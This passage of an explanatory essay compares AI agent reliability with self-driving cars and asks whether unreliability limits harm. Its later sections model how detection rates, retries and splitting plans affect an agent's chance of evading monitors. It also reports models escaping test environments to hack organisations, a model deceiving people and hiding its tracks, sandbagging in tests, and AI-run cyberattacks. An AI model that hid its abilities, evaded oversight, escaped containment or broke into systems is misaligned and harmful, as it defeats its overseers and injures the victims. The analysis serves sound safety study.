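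Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reached about 99.997% reliability with a text-generating model, and Vance expected each further nine to take the same amount of engineering effort. Drivers were about five nines ahead, meaning their failure rate was about 100,000 times lower. If the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, closing that gap at the pace of software time horizons would take about five and a half years with a doubling every four months, or nearly ten years with a doubling every seven.

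Vance called these numbers rough, and readers gave reasons to think they overstate the gap. Most of a driver's decisions are not matters of life and death because the driver can correct them with the next one, such as by steering back after drifting towards the edge of the lane. Another reader noted that surgery used to be much deadlier and is safer now because of better tools, procedures and training as well as the surgeons themselves. Road engineers have likewise spent a century making drivers' mistakes less deadly. Agents might not need ten nines if people built similar safeguards around them.

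Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same work comes from his experience at Tesla. He told Patel that the company went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, which works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, close to Ord's figure of two years. METR's later measurement of Tesla's system implies a much slower pace, about five and a half years per nine. Karpathy's and METR's figures cover different periods, and Karpathy was plainly unsure of his.

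Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, some may take less time than others. A company that doubles its staff and computing power can do the same work sooner. Likewise, in software reliability growth models, each nine arrives sooner when use grows faster. Someone who accepts Karpathy's rule can therefore still expect a short wait if they think the effort going into agents will keep growing quickly.

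Karpathy also argued that serious software needs to be as reliable as driving, since one mistake could expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, but a coding agent would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner because it produces code constantly. For example, an agent that worked 50 times as fast as a person, with the same error rate per task, would make a mistake about every seven weeks instead of every seven years. To make no more mistakes per year than a person, it would need an error rate per task 50 times lower.

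Rabanser and colleagues expect each additional nine of reliability to be about equally hard to gain. An agent that took a year to go from 90% to 99% would then need another year to reach 99.9%, and would never reach 100%. This expectation contradicts a much more optimistic projection that they considered and rejected, in which their reliability scores keep rising in a straight line and agents become fully reliable in three years.

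Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that agents built on language models are on track for the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability they want in high-stakes work. If time horizons double every four months, the three curves put 99.9% success 38 to 63 months behind 50% success, and 99.999% success 64 to 107 months behind. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and more computation, will improve every aspect of reliability together. If each aspect needs its own painstaking work, the recent growth of time horizons is a poor guide to when agents will reach these higher success rates.

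In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan gave a further reason for delay. He argued that agents will have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want to rely on an agent that is still learning, such as an AI travel agent whose mistakes could leave them stranded.

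### Why the wait could be short

Cotra replied that agents might learn most of what they need from games, code and simulated workplaces, where experience is easy to collect. She also doubted that reliability had to improve one step at a time, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. She thought models lacked a few specific abilities, especially noticing and correcting their own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once those abilities reached the human level, much of the remaining unreliability could disappear without years of collecting examples of failures.

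Under the formula for checking with a constant hazard, an agent that catches and corrects half of its remaining errors doubles its horizon, which would otherwise take four months at the recent pace. Correcting 90% would save 13 months, and correcting 99% would save 27 months, more than the 24-month wait for 99% success. These savings apply only to errors that agents do not already correct, because METR's horizons include whatever checking its agents do now.

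The evidence for Cotra's view is mixed. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that agents are getting better at repairing mistakes they run into, but the Princeton tests show less clear progress in checking for mistakes when they need to.

Narayanan thought the gap between capability and reliability would most likely take a long time to close, but he conceded that it might not. He said that a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent would be "super convincing" evidence against his view, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. So would any real-world skill, such as driving, that a company developed almost entirely in a laboratory.

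Another argument for a short wait is that driving is an unusual job. Most of it is easy, and the driver mainly has to avoid mistakes in the rare hard moments. An AI researcher who had lost a series of bets on self-driving cars wrote in 2023 that most work is different. Software engineers have time to think, and they write tests to check their work. Exceptional moments in such jobs are more often opportunities than potential disasters. The researcher did accept one general lesson from cars, that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest.

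### Driving and agent work compared

| | Driving | Agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Often injury or death | Anything from a wasted minute to a leak of personal data |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | Drafts and code have earlier versions, but sent emails and payments may be final |
| Time to react | Often less than a second | Usually minutes or hours, enough to check or ask |
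| Computing | A computer in the car, with limited power | Large models in data centres, with several attempts if needed |
| Testing | At driving speed on public roads, or in a simulator | Many copies at once in a test environment, if someone can judge the results |
| Supervision | A person watches the whole journey | A person can often review the finished work |

Most of these differences favour agents, but not for every task. An agent that trades shares or controls machinery also has little time to react and cannot take back its actions. Patel suggested that the need for quick responses forces cars to use small models, perhaps with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Karpathy roughly agreed, but expected agents to face their own limits once companies have to serve them to huge numbers of people.

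Supervision may be the most important difference. Suppose a report takes a person four hours to write and half an hour to check. An agent that succeeds half the time leaves the person with half an hour of checking for every report and four hours of writing for every second one. The average is two and a half hours, so the agent saves more than a third of the person's time. (This assumes that the person catches every bad report.)

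A self-driving car with a safety driver saves no labour, even if it needs help only once in a thousand trips, because the driver has to watch every trip. Car companies therefore had to pay for years of testing before they could remove the driver. Developers can earn money from AI agents that are still unreliable, and each use can expose a fault to fix. If reliability depends on how much a system is used in the real world, this should help agents improve faster than cars did.

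However, an agent that saves a reviewer's time may still be too unreliable to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues separate augmentation, in which a person uses the agent's output, from automation, in which the agent acts directly. A coding assistant that sometimes picks a bad variable name is a nuisance when a person reviews its work, but the same carelessness is unacceptable in an agent that runs a plant. Augmentation also saves less time when checking the output takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it might for a legal argument that rests on dozens of cases.

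Karpathy granted that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than anything physical, but he still expected agents to face non-technical obstacles such as law, insurance and public hostility. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for agents. None of the waits calculated from time horizons include such delays.

### The success rate that a task needs

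Because tasks differ so much in what a failure costs, there is no single date at which agents become reliable enough.

| Task | What happens after a failure | Success needed | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a proof that a computer can check | The checker rejects it | 1% | none | none |
| Drafting code or a report for review | The reviewer corrects or rewrites it | 50% | none | none |
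| Collecting data, with spot checks | Some errors stay in the data | 90% | 11 to 18 months | 19 to 32 months |
| Booking travel that the user can cancel | The user loses time or a small fee | 95% | 15 to 25 months | 26 to 44 months |
| Answering customers without review | A customer acts on a wrong answer | 99% | 24 to 41 months | 43 to 71 months |
| Making payments without approval | Money goes to the wrong person | 99.9% | 38 to 63 months | 66 to 110 months |
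| Controlling an industrial plant | People may be hurt | 99.999% | 64 to 107 months | 113 to 188 months |

*Illustrative calculation. The success rates are rough judgements. Each wait starts when agents can do that task half the time, and the range covers the three curves.*

Proof search can begin before agents succeed on half their attempts, because a mathematician with a proof checker can run hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works. With a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 1% of the time is 6.6 times its 50% horizon. At the recent pace, agents would therefore reach a 1% success rate on tasks of a given length about 11 months before they reach 50%. Retrying would not help where the agent lacks the skill, as seems to have been the case in most of GPT-5's failures on two-hour tasks.

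Narayanan saw the same pattern in products on sale in early 2025. He found that tools for researching a question and writing a report were more useful than agents that shop on the web. Both take a series of steps, but the user of a shopping agent loses money on a bad purchase, while a reader can ignore a bad paragraph.

Ho thinks that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or higher, though he says the right figure is unclear in general. The required rate depends partly on how people arrange the work. With a 99.9% success rate, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a month for a company should be expected to make about one mistake in that time. That may be tolerable if every payment is under $50, but not if one could be $1 million. If the company required a person to approve the large payments, it could hand over the small ones a year or more earlier.

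Many jobs include tasks from several rows of the table. A bookkeeper, for example, collects receipts, drafts reports, answers clients and pays suppliers. An agent could take over collecting receipts and drafting reports several years before it could take over paying suppliers, so the bookkeeper's job would change long before an agent could do all of it alone.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

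Forecasts about self-driving cars have often been too early. In early 2016, one researcher bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. The researcher lost the bets, as only Phoenix clearly counted by then. But nearly all of the researcher's acquaintances had thought the prediction was less than 50% likely to come true, and the three who worked on self-driving cars had thought it was crazy.

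When the bets came due, the researcher guessed that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a service in another two and a half years, which would be about January 2026. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had opened in four more cities, for a total of ten metropolitan areas (*Ready to Ride*, 2026). A strict judge might not accept this, because Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities and new riders at first needed an invitation. Waymo opened the Dallas service to everyone on 4 August (Waymo, 2026). By early September it was offering rides to the public in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

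Self-driving services therefore took about ten years from the original bet to reach ten cities, rather than a little over seven. The forecast was too early by about a third, a much smaller error than one might expect from the reputation of self-driving cars. However, serving ten cities was the easier part of the problem, and is far from having a car that can replace a driver anywhere.

Forecasts of what AI models can do have instead mostly been too pessimistic. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well.

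| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
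| AI solves a famous open maths problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

*Forecasts and outcomes as Todd reports them.*

Todd's predictions were among the boldest, but they still underestimated the pace of progress. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often guessed halfway between. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so a forecaster who assumed a doubling every four months would so far have done better than one who assumed every seven.

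Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results and found that most were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The annual State of AI Report grades 33 of its 69 predictions since 2018 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as even the very aggressive scenario *AI 2027* described.

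Most of the forecasts that were too slow were about AI's performance on tests with checkable answers, where a failed attempt does little harm. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Such effects depend much more than test performance does on whether employers can leave agents to work alone. This pattern is what one would expect if agents gained abilities quickly and became dependable several years later, though it could also arise because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

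## Whether unreliability prevents large-scale harm

If agents need several more years before a company can let them make payments alone, they may need at least as long before they can carry out a dangerous plan alone. This argument assumes that an AI acting alone would need a long chain of actions to do serious harm, that unreliable agents fail to complete such chains, that people notice the failed attempts, and that they respond in time to prevent a successful one.

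The argument concerns an AI pursuing a harmful aim without human help. A criminal using agents can correct their mistakes, or target thousands of victims and accept that most attempts will fail.

### How long a dangerous plan has to be

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. To cause this, an AI system would probably have to hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it, carry out complex plans over long periods, and keep running when people tried to shut it down. This kind of harm therefore requires a long chain of steps that all succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each of five independent stages would complete all five about 3% of the time.

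An agent can help break into a company without working unsupervised for very long. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, the agent worked for one to six hours at a time before a person reviewed its results. METR measures a task by how long it would take a person, who might have needed much longer, so these could still count as long tasks. Many such data thefts could add up to a large harm, even if no single theft is a catastrophe and no agent completes a very long task.

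### What repeated attempts are worth

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time is useless for most office work, but with 22 independent attempts it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). At a 1% success rate, it would need about 230 attempts for the same chance. Unreliability alone therefore makes success slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

Failed attempts can also alert people. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a chance *d* that someone notices it and ends the effort for good. An attempt then has three possible results: the agent succeeds, someone stops it, or it tries again from the same position. Only the first two end the process, so the chance that it ends in success is

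*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 50%, the agent has about an 18% chance of succeeding before someone stops it. If people notice only 5% of failures, its chance is about 69%.

| Success per attempt | People stop it after 50% of failures | After 5% | After 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

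*Chance that an agent succeeds before someone stops it. Calculated from the formula, assuming independent attempts and no limit on their number.*

When an agent is unlikely to succeed on any one attempt and its failures are unlikely to be noticed, its chance of causing harm before someone stops it depends almost entirely on the ratio between those two probabilities. Making the agent ten times as likely to succeed raises that chance about as much as making its failures one-tenth as likely to be noticed. Protection therefore depends on detection and response as much as on the agent's reliability.

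Real attempts are not independent. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, about two-thirds of the failures probably came from tasks it never completed. On such tasks, 22 attempts may be little more likely to produce a success than one. But an agent or its user can learn from each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

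An agent could also avoid detection by waiting until it was likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model can hide its abilities, people may see no failed attempts before the first serious one. But to time an attempt this way, an agent must know when it will succeed. Unreliability offers some protection here, because the Princeton tests found that even some of the most accurate agents were barely better than chance at telling their successes from their failures.

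Long plans give people more time to notice them. If monitors have a 1% chance of spotting a plan in each hour that it runs, they will catch 80% of plans that last 160 hours, but only 15% of those that last 16 hours. An agent working at ten times human speed could do a month of human work in those 16 hours.

### Whether anyone notices

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* explains that the models were taking a test of hacking skills and searched for the answers. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not disclose that its models were responsible until 21 July. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs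 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also entered OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search the records of its own tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. None of the targets had noticed, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). A check of 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of the three break-ins.

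Agents can also try to avoid detection. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that on 28 July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 deceived people with a fake identity, broke into a system without authorisation and tried to hide what it had done.

These cases are a poor guide to how often people would notice a similar attack in ordinary use. Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, and OpenAI had also removed safeguards. Still, Anthropic learned about its three break-ins only by looking back, even though a developer has good reason to watch closely when it tests a model's hacking skills.

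Ordinary mistakes may make harmful attempts harder to recognise. If a company's agents fail at 20% of 10,000 tasks in a month, its staff have 2,000 failures to explain. When they find that an agent opened files it did not need, they may reasonably assume that it made a mistake. The same behaviour would look more suspicious in a more reliable agent.

Frequent failures can also lead to closer supervision. If an agent completes a job a third of the time, a person who reviews every attempt will see an average of three records for each finished job. These extra records help only if the reviewer checks what the agent did, not just whether the result is usable.

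The response was faster than the detection. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs that a model might have reached the internet, and notified the affected organisations four days later. In August, OpenAI said it would pause some testing of an unreleased model called Astra because of its advances in coding and cybersecurity.

### When a person corrects the errors

An unreliable agent may need little human help to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it.

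Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Unreliability was a much smaller obstacle when a person directed the attack. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Some results were also easy to check, such as whether a stolen password worked. The attackers benefited from the same division of labour that makes an unreliable agent useful in an office. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can take on five to ten times as many targets.

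An AI agent's unreliability gives little protection against a competent person who wants to do harm. It gives more protection when the person is a beginner, who may not recognise a result the agent invented, or when a mistake takes weeks to show up.

Anthropic, the model's developer, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. It could do this because the attackers were using its service. If attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot monitor them this way.

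Later attacks needed even less human work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had used agents to do nearly all the work of taking data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). That month, Anthropic also warned that one person directing agents could now run a hacking campaign on the scale of a state's (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*).

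### Many cheap attempts

Some attackers no longer correct their agents' errors. In November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the entire break-in without human involvement. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system combined several agents and used both leading commercial models and models on the attackers' own machines. Data on one of their servers suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

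The system was fast but left obvious traces. Many AI-written attacks also do not work. In October, the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared, probably written by AI, and most did not work.

A low success rate matters less when an attacker has many targets. With a 0.1% chance of success per target, an attacker who tries 10,000 organisations can expect ten successes. A target that notices a failed attempt protects itself, but the attacker moves to the next one. To stop the campaign, someone has to identify the attacker, shut down the system or warn the other targets.

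If the attacker continues after each success, the expected number of successes before someone ends the campaign is *p* / ((1 − *p*)*d*), where *d* is now the chance that a failure ends the whole campaign. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 0.1%, the attacker can expect about ten successes. If organisations shared warnings so well that *d* rose to 10%, the expected number would fall to about 0.1.

Low costs also bring in targets that were previously not worth the effort, as the title of Shao's article suggests. Suppose a skilled hacker spends $5,000 worth of time on each attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. An attack pays only if a success is worth more than $50,000. An agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 0.5% of the time is 20 times less reliable, but it breaks even at $4,000. (The figures are invented.)

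Attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's makers have also increased. Google counted attackers exploiting 22 such flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not separate out attacks that used AI, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

### How far expert judgment has changed

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues argued that unreliability limited the risk of loss of control. Agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause it, in their view, because they failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not handle unexpected events. Models had disabled simulated monitoring in laboratory tests, and in at least one study a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers. But models that did such things typically failed in basic ways or were detected. Current systems also could not reliably complete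 some of the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. They concluded that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

It added that time horizons were lengthening rapidly. Between January and November 2026, METR's estimate for the leading agents doubled nearly three times, about twice as often as under the older trend of one doubling every seven months.

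The incidents of July 2026 also weaken the observation that misbehaving models usually fail or get caught, because they took place on real systems outside the laboratory and in at least three cases the targets noticed nothing. Loss of control, as the report defines it, would require a system to keep going despite serious efforts to stop it. The incidents don't meet that definition, since Anthropic could end its tests within a day.

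Experts interviewed by ABC News disagreed about how worrying the incidents were. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, asked how a rural hospital could defend itself if a well-secured technology company could not. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, thought the models had only pursued the goals people gave them and found a hole in a badly built test environment. His point about the models' aims is less reassuring about their abilities, which would be the same if a person gave them a more harmful goal.

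Companies' assessments of hacking changed more quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic considered agents' invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, Google reported an attack without human involvement. Agents may have managed this without becoming much more truthful, because an attacker who runs thousands of cheap attempts can ignore the ones that fail.

### When agents could complete month-long plans

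In a February 2026 forum post, an analyst estimated when agents could carry out month-long plans, counting a month as 160 working hours. The analyst started from a 50% horizon of five hours, doubled it every seven months, and used a Weibull curve with *k* fixed at 0.7. On these assumptions, agents would complete such plans 10% of the time by about July 2027, 25% by March 2028 and 50% by January 2029. The analyst saw the time until then as useful for safety research, but explicitly left out misuse by people.

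The analyst expected the 50% horizon to reach 40 hours in November 2027, but it did so a year earlier, with METR's result for GPT-6 Astra. On the same curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a month-long plan 16% of the time, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. If the hazard were constant, a single attempt would succeed 6% of the time. Two more doublings would bring the 50% horizon to a month, by July 2027 if each takes four months or by January 2028 if each takes seven.

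These dates are probably too early for a dangerous plan. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program can check, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. In 2025, METR found that agents' horizons for some computer-use tasks were 40 times shorter than for software. If the same gap applies to hostile, messy tasks, agents would reach the same milestone nearly two years later at the recent pace. Progress could also slow. The analyst thought there was a 40% to 50% chance of a marked slowdown in AI investment by the end of 2027. If horizons then doubled only every two years, two doublings would take four years.

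An agent might try to avoid the problem by splitting a long plan among several others, but the analyst calculated that this would make success less likely. With a 40-hour horizon, each of ten agents would have a 69% chance of completing a 16-hour part, so all ten would succeed only 2.6% of the time, compared with 16% for one agent attempting the whole plan. This result assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, which METR's data do not establish. It also assumes that nobody retries failed parts. If an agent can identify and retry them, splitting the plan makes success much more likely.

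### Whether early failures teach caution

Unreliable agents might make the world safer by failing visibly before they can do serious damage. A commenter in another forum debate thought it would be good news if small problems from reckless use made companies hold back from using agents. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support. Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic had searched its own records, Meta had disclosed a similar break-in and OpenAI had paused some of its tests. If the first model to escape had been much more capable, people would have had less time to learn from it.

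But people can also get used to failures. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. OpenAI's pause cannot have delayed GPT-6 Astra for long, since METR had published a time horizon for it by November. Similarly, California did not suspend Cruise's self-driving permits until nine months after San Francisco officials had complained about stalled cars.

Individual users may become less careful too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Users of Claude Code also supervise it less as they gain experience, although many may have learned where less supervision is safe.

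Cheap computing could make companies less likely to investigate why an agent failed. If an agent takes 80 steps at five cents each, another attempt costs $4, while fifteen minutes of an expert's time to diagnose the failure costs $37.50 at $150 an hour. A company that only wants the finished work will usually save money by running the agent again.

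## Accidents from partly capable systems

An agent does not need a harmful aim to do damage. It may delete the wrong files or pay the wrong supplier while doing an ordinary job. The expected harm from such accidents is the product of four numbers:

harm = exposure × failure rate × share of failures not caught × severity

Exposure here is the number of tasks, and severity is the average damage from a failure that nobody catches. A better agent has a lower failure rate, but people may also use it more, check it less and give it more important work, and any of these can cancel out the improvement.

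### How improvement can raise harm

Suppose a company's agents fail at 1 task in 100, and the staff who check the work miss 1% of the failures. One task in 10,000 then ends in an uncaught failure. New agents fail at only 1 task in 1,000, but the staff see so few failures that they stop looking closely and miss 20% of them. Uncaught failures double to 1 task in 5,000, even though the new agents fail a tenth as often.

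| | Tasks a month | Failure rate | Share missed | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1% | 100 |
| New model | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| New model, ten times the use | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Later model, no checking | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Still later model, no checking | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 100 |

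*Illustrative calculation with invented figures.*

The increase is temporary if the severity of failures stays the same. Once the failure rate falls below 1 in 10,000, each task is safer than it was at the start, even if nobody checks the work. Getting there from 1 in 100 takes two more nines of reliability, or roughly two to four years at the recent pace of growth in software time horizons. Growing use makes the dangerous period longer. With ten times as many tasks and no checking, the failure rate has to reach 1 in 100,000 before total harm returns to its original level.

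Severity is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 999 uncaught failures in 1,000 cost $10 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010. After 100 failures, a company would have a 90% chance of having seen only the $10 kind, in which case it would underestimate the average a hundredfold.

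### Why people stop catching failures

The problem is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed it in people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. But they are out of practice, because the machine has been doing the work. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had gained their skills by running the plants by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

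Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't reliably keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

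Someone reviewing an agent's finished work usually has more time to catch mistakes than a pilot or a driver does. But a programmer who receives 2,000 lines of code from an agent lacks the understanding that comes from writing them.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study of ten people who spent a month with a Volvo that steers and controls its speed but needs constant supervision. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

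In a larger study, 29 Volvo drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Two of the three groups became more distracted during the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

IIHS also reports on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system. The car displayed a reminder when it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and gave stronger warnings if they did not respond. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, roughly one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the number that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they looked away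 from the road around the reminders more often than before.

The same could happen with an agent that asks for permission before every action. Its user may learn to click "approve" without reading, and the records would still show that a person had approved everything.

Even a person who is watching may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers must also understand that they need to act.

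Drivers may react late even when they have no reason to trust the automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) told 48 people in a simulator that the car could not detect hazards. When driving by hand, most responded before a possible hazard became a real one. With the automation on, they were more likely to respond only afterwards.

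Failures without an alarm add to the difficulty. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that drivers' reaction times to steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy the driver was. Its model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible situations. Many agent failures are also silent, such as a wrong figure in a well-written report.

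Most of these studies are small, and they mainly measure attention or reactions in controlled conditions. None shows how quickly the share of missed failures rises as a system improves, so the increase from 1% to 20% in the example is a guess.

### Crashes with a person supervising

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

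The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for a second, both to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. The driver was looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times and had spent nearly a third of this trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

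The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video of drivers. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar could interfere with the radar of Uber's own system. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had a practical reason for each change, but together the changes left one distracted person as the main safeguard.

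Supervising an automated system for long periods drastically reduces people's ability to take back control, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. The paper argues that anyone assigning blame should therefore consider what the driver was able to do. Blaming the driver also does little to prevent further crashes if the system makes inattention likely.

Tesla's Autopilot led to similar crashes on a larger scale. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for such a capable system, and that this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Owners of older Teslas could fool the steering wheel sensor by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs.

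In 78 of the crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records Tesla's conclusion that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. The recall covered more than 2 million cars, Quartz reported, and NHTSA soon opened another investigation into whether the fix had worked, because some of the updated cars had crashed.

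In October 2025, the regulator began investigating 58 reports of traffic violations and crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's newer supervised system, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and hit another vehicle.

Some crashes of cars with driver assistance are not the software's fault. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

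### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

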